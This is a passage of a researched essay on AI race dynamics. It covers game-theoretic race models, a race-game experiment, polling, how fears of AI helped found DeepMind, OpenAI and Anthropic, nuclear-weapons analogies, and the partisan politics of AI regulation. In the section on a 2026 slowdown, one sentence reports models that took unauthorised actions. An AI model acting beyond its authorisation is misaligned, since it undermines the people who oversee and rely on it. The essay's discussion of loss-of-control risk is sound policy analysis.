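| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| New investment halves the lead | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The follower now thinks losing is as bad as disaster | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Enmity falls | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% |
| New investment halves the lead, but enmity falls too | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |

In this model, publicity can therefore help or hurt, depending on what the audience learns. If investors learn only that AI will be powerful, they may fund the team in second place and shrink the lead. Enmity may fall if the competitors learn that a disaster would ruin them too. The risk depends on the ratio of the lead to enmity, so a warning that halves both leaves the risk unchanged.

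In the model, enmity is the gap in value between winning and losing to a rival, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. If a general came to believe that the gap between winning and disaster was two and a half times as large as he had thought, enmity would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, even if he disliked the rival country as much as ever. Teaching people how bad losing control would be can therefore slow a race without making them any friendlier to their rivals.

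The calculation also uses only the follower's enmity, because the follower decides whether overtaking is worth the risk. In the model, persuading only the leader of the danger achieves nothing, since the leader still has to keep the follower from overtaking. If the United States is ahead, what Chinese leaders think may matter more than what American leaders think.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom explains in more practical terms why a small lead is dangerous. If making an AI safe took six more months after the rest of the system was finished, a developer with a three-month lead could not do that work without letting a less careful rival overtake it. It would face a similar problem if the safe version of its AI ran a hundred times slower.

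### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less about each other. They drew each team's capability at random. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 80% |
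| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in this model, partly because the top two are likely to be closer together. When every team's capability is known, the top team's average lead falls from about 0.17 with two teams to 0.08 with five. More teams don't add danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

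Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that AI development is safest when teams don't know how close their rivals are. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety, but without that knowledge it can't tell whether cutting corners would help. A warning that reveals how close competitors are could therefore do harm.

But this is not an argument for keeping quiet about the danger. The information in the model is about who is ahead, and every team already knows exactly how likely its own choices are to cause a disaster. The model therefore can't show what happens when a warning reaches teams that had underestimated the danger.

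The model also assumes that the teams race only once, so they can't build trust or punish a reckless rival later. They can't sign an agreement, and there is no regulator to stop them. The percentages illustrate an argument and are not forecasts.

### What newer models add

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how bad a loss of control would have to seem for countries to pause out of self-interest. In its model, two states each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if catastrophe seems bad enough, and both race if it seems mild compared with losing the race.

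There are two awkward possibilities in between. In the first, both states would prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. In the second, the leading state pauses and the one behind races to overtake it, which could happen if a warning reached only one government.

Roussel and colleagues also find that states race more readily when they are sure that superintelligence is possible. This supports Karnofsky's distinction. Telling a government that superintelligence is coming removes a doubt that might have kept it from racing, while explaining how people could lose control of superintelligence gives the government a reason to pause.

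The paper argues that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI, and it cites the public statements of 2023 and several polls. But these mostly show what scientists and voters think, whereas the model depends on what national leaders believe. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the kind of moratorium the paper defends.

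Knowing about the danger may not be enough to slow companies down either. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and would all suffer if any of them caused a catastrophe. In the model, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing they devote to research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%.

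The labs in this model already know that racing is extremely dangerous, and they race anyway. Making each of them spend a quarter of its computing on safety only lowers the risk to about 54%, because each still gains from going faster. The companies' September accord with the White House likewise provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race.

Gan attributes most of the racing to the contest for the prize, but this result comes partly from the method. Gan assumed how fast the labs would race, then set the strength of the contest to produce that speed. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project. The model's percentages are less reliable than its finding that a rule covering every lab would work better than one lab's restraint.

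Gan and Bostrom also reach different conclusions about openness. Bostrom expected labs that shared their code and ideas to end up closer together, which would make it harder for any of them to pause. Gan finds that if every lab published its findings immediately, the race would slow because nobody could get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real labs publish late and keep some research private. Partial openness could therefore produce the close race that Bostrom feared, while still leaving labs something to gain by getting ahead.

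### How people behave in a race game

Real people may not behave like the teams in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played companies in a two-player race. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

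The player who got further won 100 units of play money, while a single round paid a few units at most. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development every time had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

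The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy a rival's unsafe choice. For a player who had just chosen safe development in a level race, the odds of switching were nearly twice as high if the rival had chosen unsafe development in the previous round. Despite the paper's title, the evidence that falling behind led to more risk-taking was weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, those further behind were more likely to take risks next, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and only barely (p = 0.048).

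Raising the maximum risk by half made no clear difference, but this is limited evidence that warnings won't slow a race. The setback in the game affected only the winner, so one player's recklessness couldn't ruin both. The experiment therefore didn't test the part of the message that Karnofsky most wants people to hear. The players also had no way to make an agreement, which might have stopped them from copying each other's unsafe choices.

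### Does talk of a race change what the public wants?

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment, from several years before ChatGPT, on how arguments about an AI arms race affect Americans. Some participants read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read one of two warnings that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. A control group read no article.

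Only the warning that quoted Musk made much difference, lowering agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. The nationalist message did little. But the experiment may understate the effect of race talk, because everyone in it, including the control group, had first read that experts believed an AI arms race was beginning. It therefore tested only what a further message would add.

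The success of the Musk version is also hard to interpret, because the Hawking version warned of the same war and had little effect. Both versions warned of a war between two countries, which is a different danger from an AI that neither can control. Many respondents also didn't see a conflict between racing and cooperating. Among those who wanted to cooperate with China, 29% also wanted to spend more on military AI.

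Newer polls show the same mixture. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026, and only 22% said it was not too or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also reports that most Americans value this leadership.

Americans would like their country to win the AI race, but most seem to prefer safety when pollsters make them choose. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey in which a majority of voters wanted stricter rules even if that might mean giving up the lead, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents. In a 2024 poll that TIME reported, three-quarters of each party's voters preferred a careful approach over racing ahead.

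These results suggest that Karnofsky's friend is not a typical voter. They are less reassuring about the officials Karnofsky worries about most, who may lose their jobs if a rival gets ahead. A better test would be to tell one group of officials only that AI will be powerful, teach another how it could escape its builders' control, and then ask both groups how fast their country should develop it.

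Even a successful warning may win more support for national safety rules than for an international agreement. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public opinion in several countries, finds that people who see AI as riskier are more likely to prefer safety to innovation. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation to national regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and people in China preferred national regulation.

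## Did early warnings about AI help to start the race?

Warnings about AI helped inspire the founding of at least three of the leading developers: DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Founders or early investors in each feared that AI could destroy humanity, and some decided to build it themselves or to fund someone they thought would be careful. It is far harder to tell how much this sped up the race, because people were also developing AI for profit and out of curiosity.

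In February 2023, Sam Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In the tweet, which the newsletter Smoking Robot reproduces, Altman also credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Yudkowsky had recently accused AI developers of endangering everyone, so Altman was probably teasing him, and the claim that he did more than anyone else deserves little weight. The claims about DeepMind and OpenAI hold up fairly well.

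### DeepMind's first backers

Yudkowsky's institute ran the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and the investor Peter Thiel paid for it. Demis Hassabis spoke there in 2010. According to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*, he had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and his real aim was one minute with Thiel. Alton writes in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

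People worried about AI therefore helped DeepMind raise money, but Thiel wasn't investing out of caution. He had said in 2009 that he was more afraid of the technology taking too long to arrive than of a robot uprising.

Jaan Tallinn did invest in DeepMind out of fear of AI. Yudkowsky had persuaded him of the danger in March 2009. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Tallinn says he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He joined DeepMind's board, but his fund ended up with only about 1% of the company, and DeepMind could probably have raised that money elsewhere.

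Musk also bought a stake in DeepMind, and Fortune (2017) reports that he wanted to keep an eye on AI, not make a profit. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* records that in 2014 he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" and called for regulatory oversight. He also tried to buy all of DeepMind that year, but Google bought it instead.

*Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, adds that Musk may have prompted Google's purchase by boasting about his investment to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Facebook's offer is good evidence that fear was no longer necessary to attract money, since by 2014 a large company without much interest in superintelligence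 would pay a huge sum for a team of AI researchers.

### How OpenAI began

Musk and Altman both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Altman recommended it on his blog in February 2015. He wrote there that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and three months later he proposed building it.

Altman's proposal is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a LessWrong compilation of emails released through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and on the company's own blog. Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman was thinking in what Karnofsky calls the competition frame, although he had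 read the book and understood the danger.

In June Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that a foundation would own the technology. He and Musk had also discussed a public letter about regulation. Altman suggested holding back this public warning until the lab was under way, and Musk agreed.

Fear of DeepMind soon began to make the race more expensive. Musk wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his researchers huge counteroffers, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should do whatever it took to hire the best people.

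Critics saw the problem almost immediately. In December 2015, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't. If Dr. Good publishes his discoveries, as OpenAI was promising to do, Dr. Amoral can use them without waiting for the tests. Somebody emailed the essay to Musk. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that the lab could share less as it got closer to powerful AI, and that in the meantime sharing everything helped with recruitment.

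*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a post from 2017, made the simpler objection that DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work, but a credible rival made stopping risky. This is the same effect as shrinking the lead in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

### What the founders wanted

Only some of the OpenAI founders' fears were about AI escaping human control. Musk testified in April 2026 that the company essentially came out of an argument with Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But the founders also worried that Hassabis might use AI to become a dictator. By 2017 Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, had the same worry about Musk. They told him in an email that his plan could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with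 Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*).

OpenAI's founders also had ordinary ambitions for money and control. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk wanted to be chief executive with majority control, and that he left in 2018 after a power struggle. During the negotiations over control, Brockman wrote in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune calls the notes the most damaging single piece of evidence for Musk's claim that the others had deceived him.

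In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours without ruling on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the trial did not settle what anyone had intended. The emails are better evidence of intent than the testimony, because in 2015 the founders were writing about safety to each other, not to a jury. But both sides later had reasons to be selective about which emails they published.

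One commenter on the emails suspects that Musk's quarrel with Page hardly mattered. In the commenter's view, men like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing in the world and believe they would do it better than anyone else, so Musk would have found some other fault with his competitors. This is plausible, but the warnings are still relevant, because ambitious people have to learn what the most important thing is, and Bostrom's book gave them reasons to think it was AI.

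### Anthropic and the push for larger models

Safety research also gave OpenAI a reason to build larger language models. The fullest account is *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an openly one-sided Effective Altruism Forum post that draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Dario Amodei, who led safety research at OpenAI, wanted to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. For that, he needed a model that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values, and OpenAI's first language model, GPT-1, was too weak.

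His team helped to build GPT-2, and he then argued for making GPT-3 as large as possible. He reasoned that if OpenAI scaled up fast but delayed the release, it would gain a lead and could use the time to make the model safe. He wanted to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of the best available chips, when most researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues preferred to go more gradually.

The plan depended on rivals not catching up, yet in January 2020 Amodei and his colleagues published their "scaling laws". These showed that a language model improves predictably as developers increase its size, training data and computing power. Any company with enough money could now estimate how much it would gain from building a larger model.

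Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, partly because they thought OpenAI wasn't focused enough on safety, according to people who spoke to Semafor. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. He was glad to see a company focused on safety but also thought "this is proliferation", since another developer might speed up the competition. Two years later he concluded that his plan of steering AI by investing in it had failed.

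Anthropic was cautious at first. Tallinn says it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. However, the LessWrong review reports that OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in November 2022 after hearing a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot. If so, Anthropic's existence sped up OpenAI even while Anthropic was delaying its own release.

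### Would the race have started anyway?

Some kind of race would very probably have started without the warnings. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and their work did not depend on the idea that AI could cause extinction. It is harder to tell how many years earlier the race began because of the warnings. The table shows what we would expect to see under each explanation.

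| Possible cause | What one would expect to find | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI | People who had heard the warnings fund or found labs before there is much to sell | This fits part of DeepMind's early funding, and the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Results from scaling | Rivals spend heavily once GPT-3 shows that larger models work, in 2020 | DeepMind moved some resources; the leaders of Google and Meta did not follow |
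| Commercial demand | Rivals spend heavily once the public adopts a product | Google, Meta and Chinese companies all did so after ChatGPT |
| National rivalry | Governments or national companies pay for large models before anyone has shown a profit | Chinese investors mostly waited for ChatGPT |

On this evidence, commercial demand prompted most of the investment. Hao found that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not put unlimited sums into scaling until ChatGPT succeeded. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean, who led Google's research, urged his division to pool its computing for one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT frightened them.

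But the causes in the table aren't independent. Fear of AI helped to found OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, so some of the demand that followed ChatGPT's release is an indirect effect of the warnings. National rivalry has a similar history. China announced its plan to lead the world in AI in July 2017, two months after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player.

According to a guess in the Effective Altruism Forum post, OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. That may be too high, because Google already had a capable chatbot in 2021 and was holding it back, partly out of concern for its reputation, and some start-up would probably have tested the market before long. Google's internal budgets and release plans from 2019 to 2022 would help settle this. If managers were already planning a large model and a public chatbot for 2023 or 2024, OpenAI brought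 such a product forward by a year or two.

Knowing who else had offered the early labs money would also help answer this question. Tallinn defends his investment in Anthropic by saying that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds. That is believable for 2021 but less so for DeepMind in 2010, when few investors took AGI seriously. The warnings therefore probably had their largest effect early, when labs had little other funding.

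Mallaby leans towards thinking the race was inevitable. His reviewer isn't convinced, and points out that Musk and Altman seem to have started it for reasons unrelated to China.

### Did raising awareness do more harm than good?

Some people in AI safety think it would have been better if nobody in a position to build AI had heard the warnings. On this view, Yudkowsky and Bostrom wanted the world to solve alignment before it built powerful AI, but their most successful readers left less time to do that. DeepMind might have stayed well ahead if OpenAI had not existed to chase it and Anthropic had not existed to put pressure on OpenAI.

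Karnofsky disagrees because he thinks almost nobody would have been working on the risk during the extra time. He is not neutral. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI what was then its largest grant, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. He is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, where he now works.

His argument is still serious. Extra years help little if nobody uses them, and the first developers might have been companies that had never heard of alignment. Chips would also have kept improving, so a race that began in 2027 could have moved from weak to dangerous systems faster, leaving less time to notice problems.

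The value of a delay depends on whether researchers could have made progress on alignment without powerful models to study. Five more quiet years could have been very valuable if the main difficulty is theoretical, but would have helped little if researchers need such models, because the models would have arrived later too. MIRI worked on theory for much of the quiet period and ended up disappointed. That is some evidence for Karnofsky's view, though a handful of researchers at one institute is a poor test of what a larger field could do.

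The harm is also easier to document than the good. Founders' emails can show that the warnings influenced them, but nobody can point to a catastrophe that was avoided because a researcher read *Superintelligence* in 2014. The warnings probably brought the race forward, perhaps by a year or more, and it is unclear whether the research they inspired has made up for that.

Either way, this history is weak evidence against warning the general public. Yudkowsky persuaded Tallinn over a long meal, Hassabis found Thiel through a specialist conference, and Altman emailed his proposal to Musk. These were private conversations with rich or talented people, so they were closer to the expert strategy than to a mass campaign. Karnofsky's advice to prefer long talks with people who already trust the speaker would not have prevented them.

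### Has mass publicity changed the pace?

It is hard to find a lab or a government programme that started because the general public became frightened. Spending on AI rose enormously after the public statements of 2023, but the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier is a much better explanation.

Governments responded to the warnings. Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and set up an institute to test advanced models. Neither the summit nor the institute limited how fast companies could develop AI.

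American officials and companies often answer calls for restraint by citing China. The same argument also appears in disputes that aren't about the public's fear of extinction. In a blog post about its dispute with Musk, for example, OpenAI argued that a rival should compete in the market instead of suing, writing that it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI". People who already want to develop AI quickly seem to cite China against anything that would slow them down, so the argument's use in debates about regulation doesn't show that warnings made them want to go faster.

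There is also some evidence that AI companies moved towards slowing down in 2026. Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, so that society and safety research could keep up. In September, Altman endorsed Amodei's call for a joint slowdown. This is a large change in what he will publicly support, since he had told Musk in 2015 that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible. His endorsement followed a public uproar, although the companies were also dealing with models that had taken unauthorised actions. So far the change is mostly in words, since the White House accord that followed doesn't limit the speed of development.

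Public opposition has had its clearest physical effect on data centres. Local campaigns stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed a further $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Most campaigners were worried about water, electricity bills and noise. A company that loses in one county can often build in another, so these figures overstate how much computing the industry lost.

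Shortages may have slowed AI at least as much as campaigners did. In January 2026, Hassabis said that a lack of high-bandwidth memory and a retreat from open research were limiting how fast the industry could grow (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). Anyone crediting campaigners with a slowdown would have to separate their effect from that of the parts shortage.

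### Szilard's secrecy and the letter to Roosevelt

Both sides of the argument about publicity cite nuclear weapons. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could split, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, saw that fission might lead to a bomb and tried to keep further discoveries secret.

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an attempt to keep research on nuclear fission out of print. In the spring of 1939, Szilard asked physicists to stop publishing on fission, but many refused because they wanted credit for their discoveries. He then proposed that journals record when a paper arrived but delay printing it, and some agreed. In the Soviet Union, Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that papers on fission were disappearing from the *Physical Review*. They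 took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible and pressed Moscow harder to take the idea seriously.

Secrecy may have worked better for one result. Enrico Fermi's group in New York held back measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists ruled graphite out, partly because of a faulty measurement, and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered.

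The AI equivalent of the graphite measurement would be something like the scaling laws, a specific finding that rivals can use to decide where to spend their money. Withholding such a finding might slow them down. Keeping quiet about the general danger of AI would be more like trying to hide the discovery of fission after physicists had already read about it.

In August 1939 Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted with another physicist, Eugene Wigner. It warned that fission could lead to extremely powerful bombs, and hinted that Germany was interested. People often cite the letter as a warning that started an arms programme. In some ways it resembles Altman's email to Musk, since each writer privately told a powerful man about a dangerous technology, named a rival who might get it first, and proposed getting ahead.

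But Einstein's letter had less effect than its fame suggests. Roosevelt set up a committee, which at first received only $6,000 for experiments. The large programme came after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. By April 1939 Germany and Japan had already begun looking into military uses of fission, and British physicists were urging their government to do the same. The United States would probably have built a bomb without Einstein, perhaps somewhat later. Roosevelt also had much better reason to fear Hitler than Altman had to fear Google.

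The Manhattan Project and OpenAI are most alike in that both continued after the fear that started them had faded. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project for that reason, but almost everyone else carried on. OpenAI's founders wanted to stop Google from controlling AI alone. Google has had strong competitors for years, but OpenAI has kept going as fast as before.

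### The test ban and the nuclear freeze

Mass publicity about nuclear weapons came after governments already had them. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific covered a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive ash, and one of the crew died. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in children's milk teeth. Thousands of scientists signed a petition against testing, and in 1961 tens of thousands of American women went on a one-day strike for peace.

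In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The campaigners probably deserve some of the credit, though the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the leaders themselves the year before. The treaty still allowed underground tests. The superpowers carried out hundreds more of these, and the arms race continued.

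The freeze movement of the early 1980s wanted both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the next year. The Senate did not pass one, and President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984. Three years later he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy a class of missiles. The movement may have made Reagan more willing to negotiate, but Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 probably mattered more.

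The campaigns for a test ban and a nuclear freeze carried little risk of starting a race, because generals already knew that hydrogen bombs were powerful. Similarly, the largest companies in the world already treat AI as critical to their futures, so these campaigns are a better guide than Einstein's letter to what mass publicity would do today.

Publicity may achieve less in limiting AI than it did in limiting nuclear tests. Fallout was already in children's bodies and a government could detect a rival's atmospheric test from far away, whereas AI takeover has left no such physical evidence and a training run can't be detected by sampling the air. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that controls like those on nuclear technology could suit AI if it is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. The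 most advanced AI meets the last condition because it needs huge numbers of specialised chips.

Vermeer also gives a reason not to dismiss partial agreements. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. However, if an AI agreement restricted only the release of powerful models, companies could keep developing them in private, much as the superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground after the test ban.

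## How does a new issue become partisan?

The Senate approved the nuclear test ban treaty in 1963 by 80 votes to 19, with most Democrats and most Republicans in favour. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so one on AI would have little chance if either party opposed it as a bloc. AI safety advocates therefore have good reason to care about what makes parties divide over an issue they used to ignore.

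### How voters learn which side is theirs

Most people have no firm opinion on most policies. Few voters could say, for example, whether a company should have to report an AI training run above a certain size. But most voters know which party they like, and if that party's leaders oppose a reporting rule, many of its supporters will too. Political scientists call this kind of signal from party leaders a party cue.

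LSE (2019) describes an experiment in which Democrats would support either a sales tax or an income tax, depending on which one their party supported. This changed once the researchers told them that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. Party cues also had less influence when a policy was already plainly left-wing or right-wing.

In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and McKay (2026) ran two large experiments to find out why cues work better in some situations than in others. Giving people information about a policy weakened the effect of cues, but getting them to think harder did not.

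Party cues are probably weaker in ordinary life than in most experiments, where people often read an invented text that spells out each party's position. *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, a summary of a 2025 paper by Rasmus Skytte, reports that cues in real news barely changed most people's views on policy. News articles usually give more information about the policy than the experimental texts do, and make the parties' positions less obvious.

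People also follow their party less when they suspect that someone has paid for its position. Robison found this in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, using three experiments that told some participants that lobbyists or donors had influenced the party. Super PACs are spending tens of millions of dollars on AI, so voters may often hear that a party's position on AI was paid for. That could make them less likely to follow their party, whether it supports or opposes regulation.

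Voters' views on AI already partly match their parties'. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than other voters to favour all four kinds of AI moderation in the survey, such as making a system's output safer or less biased. This could be because voters follow their parties' cues or because people who like regulation tend to choose those parties.

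### Topics that a party already owns

An issue can also become partisan because people connect it to a topic on which the parties already disagree. Political scientists say a party owns an issue when voters associate the issue with that party and trust that party more to handle it. Suppose a company uses AI to choose whom to interview for a job. People might complain that the AI discriminates by race, a subject on which both parties have had positions for decades, or that the company didn't tell applicants it was using AI, on which neither party has a position.

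Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, argue that American voters have divided over whole areas of policy rather than one issue at a time. The parties' supporters didn't always move together. On race, Republicans adopted consistently conservative positions early, while many Democrats stayed neutral or even conservative until recently. If this is right, voters may not need a separate cue about AI once it becomes part of a policy area where they have already taken sides.

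Jobs could be one of those areas. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whom AI would help and whom it would harm. A large group expected it to hurt consumers and replace workers, and preferred policies that delay job losses to ones that help workers adapt. These beliefs already followed party lines. Dolan (2026) points out in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that the survey captured only one moment and that using AI at work could still change people's minds.

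### Rejecting a problem because of its remedy

People sometimes deny that a problem exists because they dislike a proposed solution. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this in four studies, three on the environment and one on crime.

Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes the experiment on climate change. Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and considered a policy for dealing with it. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22% of the Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% when the policy relied on the free market, for example through new green technology. Democrats' beliefs did not depend on the policy.

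A carbon tax can't affect whether the forecast is correct, so the Republicans seem to have reasoned backwards from the remedy. The Democrats may have had nothing to object to. Campbell told VICE News that the free-market policy was mild and still dealt with a problem Democrats cared about. In the crime study, it was supporters of gun control who reasoned backwards, as they were more likely to play down the number of violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

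These experiments had only 120 to 188 participants, so although the effect is believable, its size is very uncertain. If 30 Republicans read each version of the climate policy, for instance, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 56 percentage points.

Campbell and another behavioural scientist, Adrienne Kafka, have since suggested that disliking a solution can also make people think the problem is unimportant. According to Outrage Overload's *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don't Talk About*, this happens when people keep hearing about the problem together with one side's solution. For example, few people objected to fighting childhood obesity until Michelle Obama championed changes to school lunches. Kafka and Campbell recommend offering several solutions, so that people who dislike one don't have to dismiss the problem.

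Offering the other side a different remedy may work better than describing the same one in its language. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* suggested that conservatives would become more favorable to environmental causes if campaigners appealed to values such as patriotism. Voit and colleagues repeated the research in 2026 and found that such appeals did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives.

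### Leaders, voters and attention

Leaders can be polarised while their voters largely agree. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, taken after Republican leaders had twice tried to stop states from regulating AI. Sixty-two percent of voters thought states should be free to regulate it, and Trump and Harris voters both strongly supported regulating AI companies. The survey came from the Institute for Family Studies, which had campaigned against blocking state AI laws but tried to word its questions neutrally.

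The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) also reports much more agreement among the public than in Congress, including on the risks of AI. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose policies that supporters of both parties had liked in earlier surveys.

A shocking event may draw attention to a problem before any politician has taken a position on it or voters have divided over it, as the reports of suicides after chatbot conversations seem to have done in 2025. Politicians then have a reason to take sides, and voters can take cues from what they say. But if most voters already want the same thing, the parties may compete to provide it. Politicians can also divide over an issue voters have hardly noticed, if lobbyists or donors care enough about it.

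Republican local officials already supported regulating AI less than Democratic ones did before AI became a big public issue, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). The gap did not clearly change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although AI got far more attention in 2023. One year may be too short for party cues to have much effect.

### What state legislators thought

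In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) give the most detailed account of how AI began to become a partisan issue. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample and Democrats 33%, compared with 54% and 45% of all state legislators.

Sixty-five percent of the legislators said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Ninety-six percent supported managing AI carefully, but that is a hard goal to oppose. The parties disagreed more about the kind of regulation and about some uses of AI.

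| Legislators' answers | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a law on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalised recommendations, as on social media | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automation of jobs | 30% | 18% |
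| Risks outweigh benefits: police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
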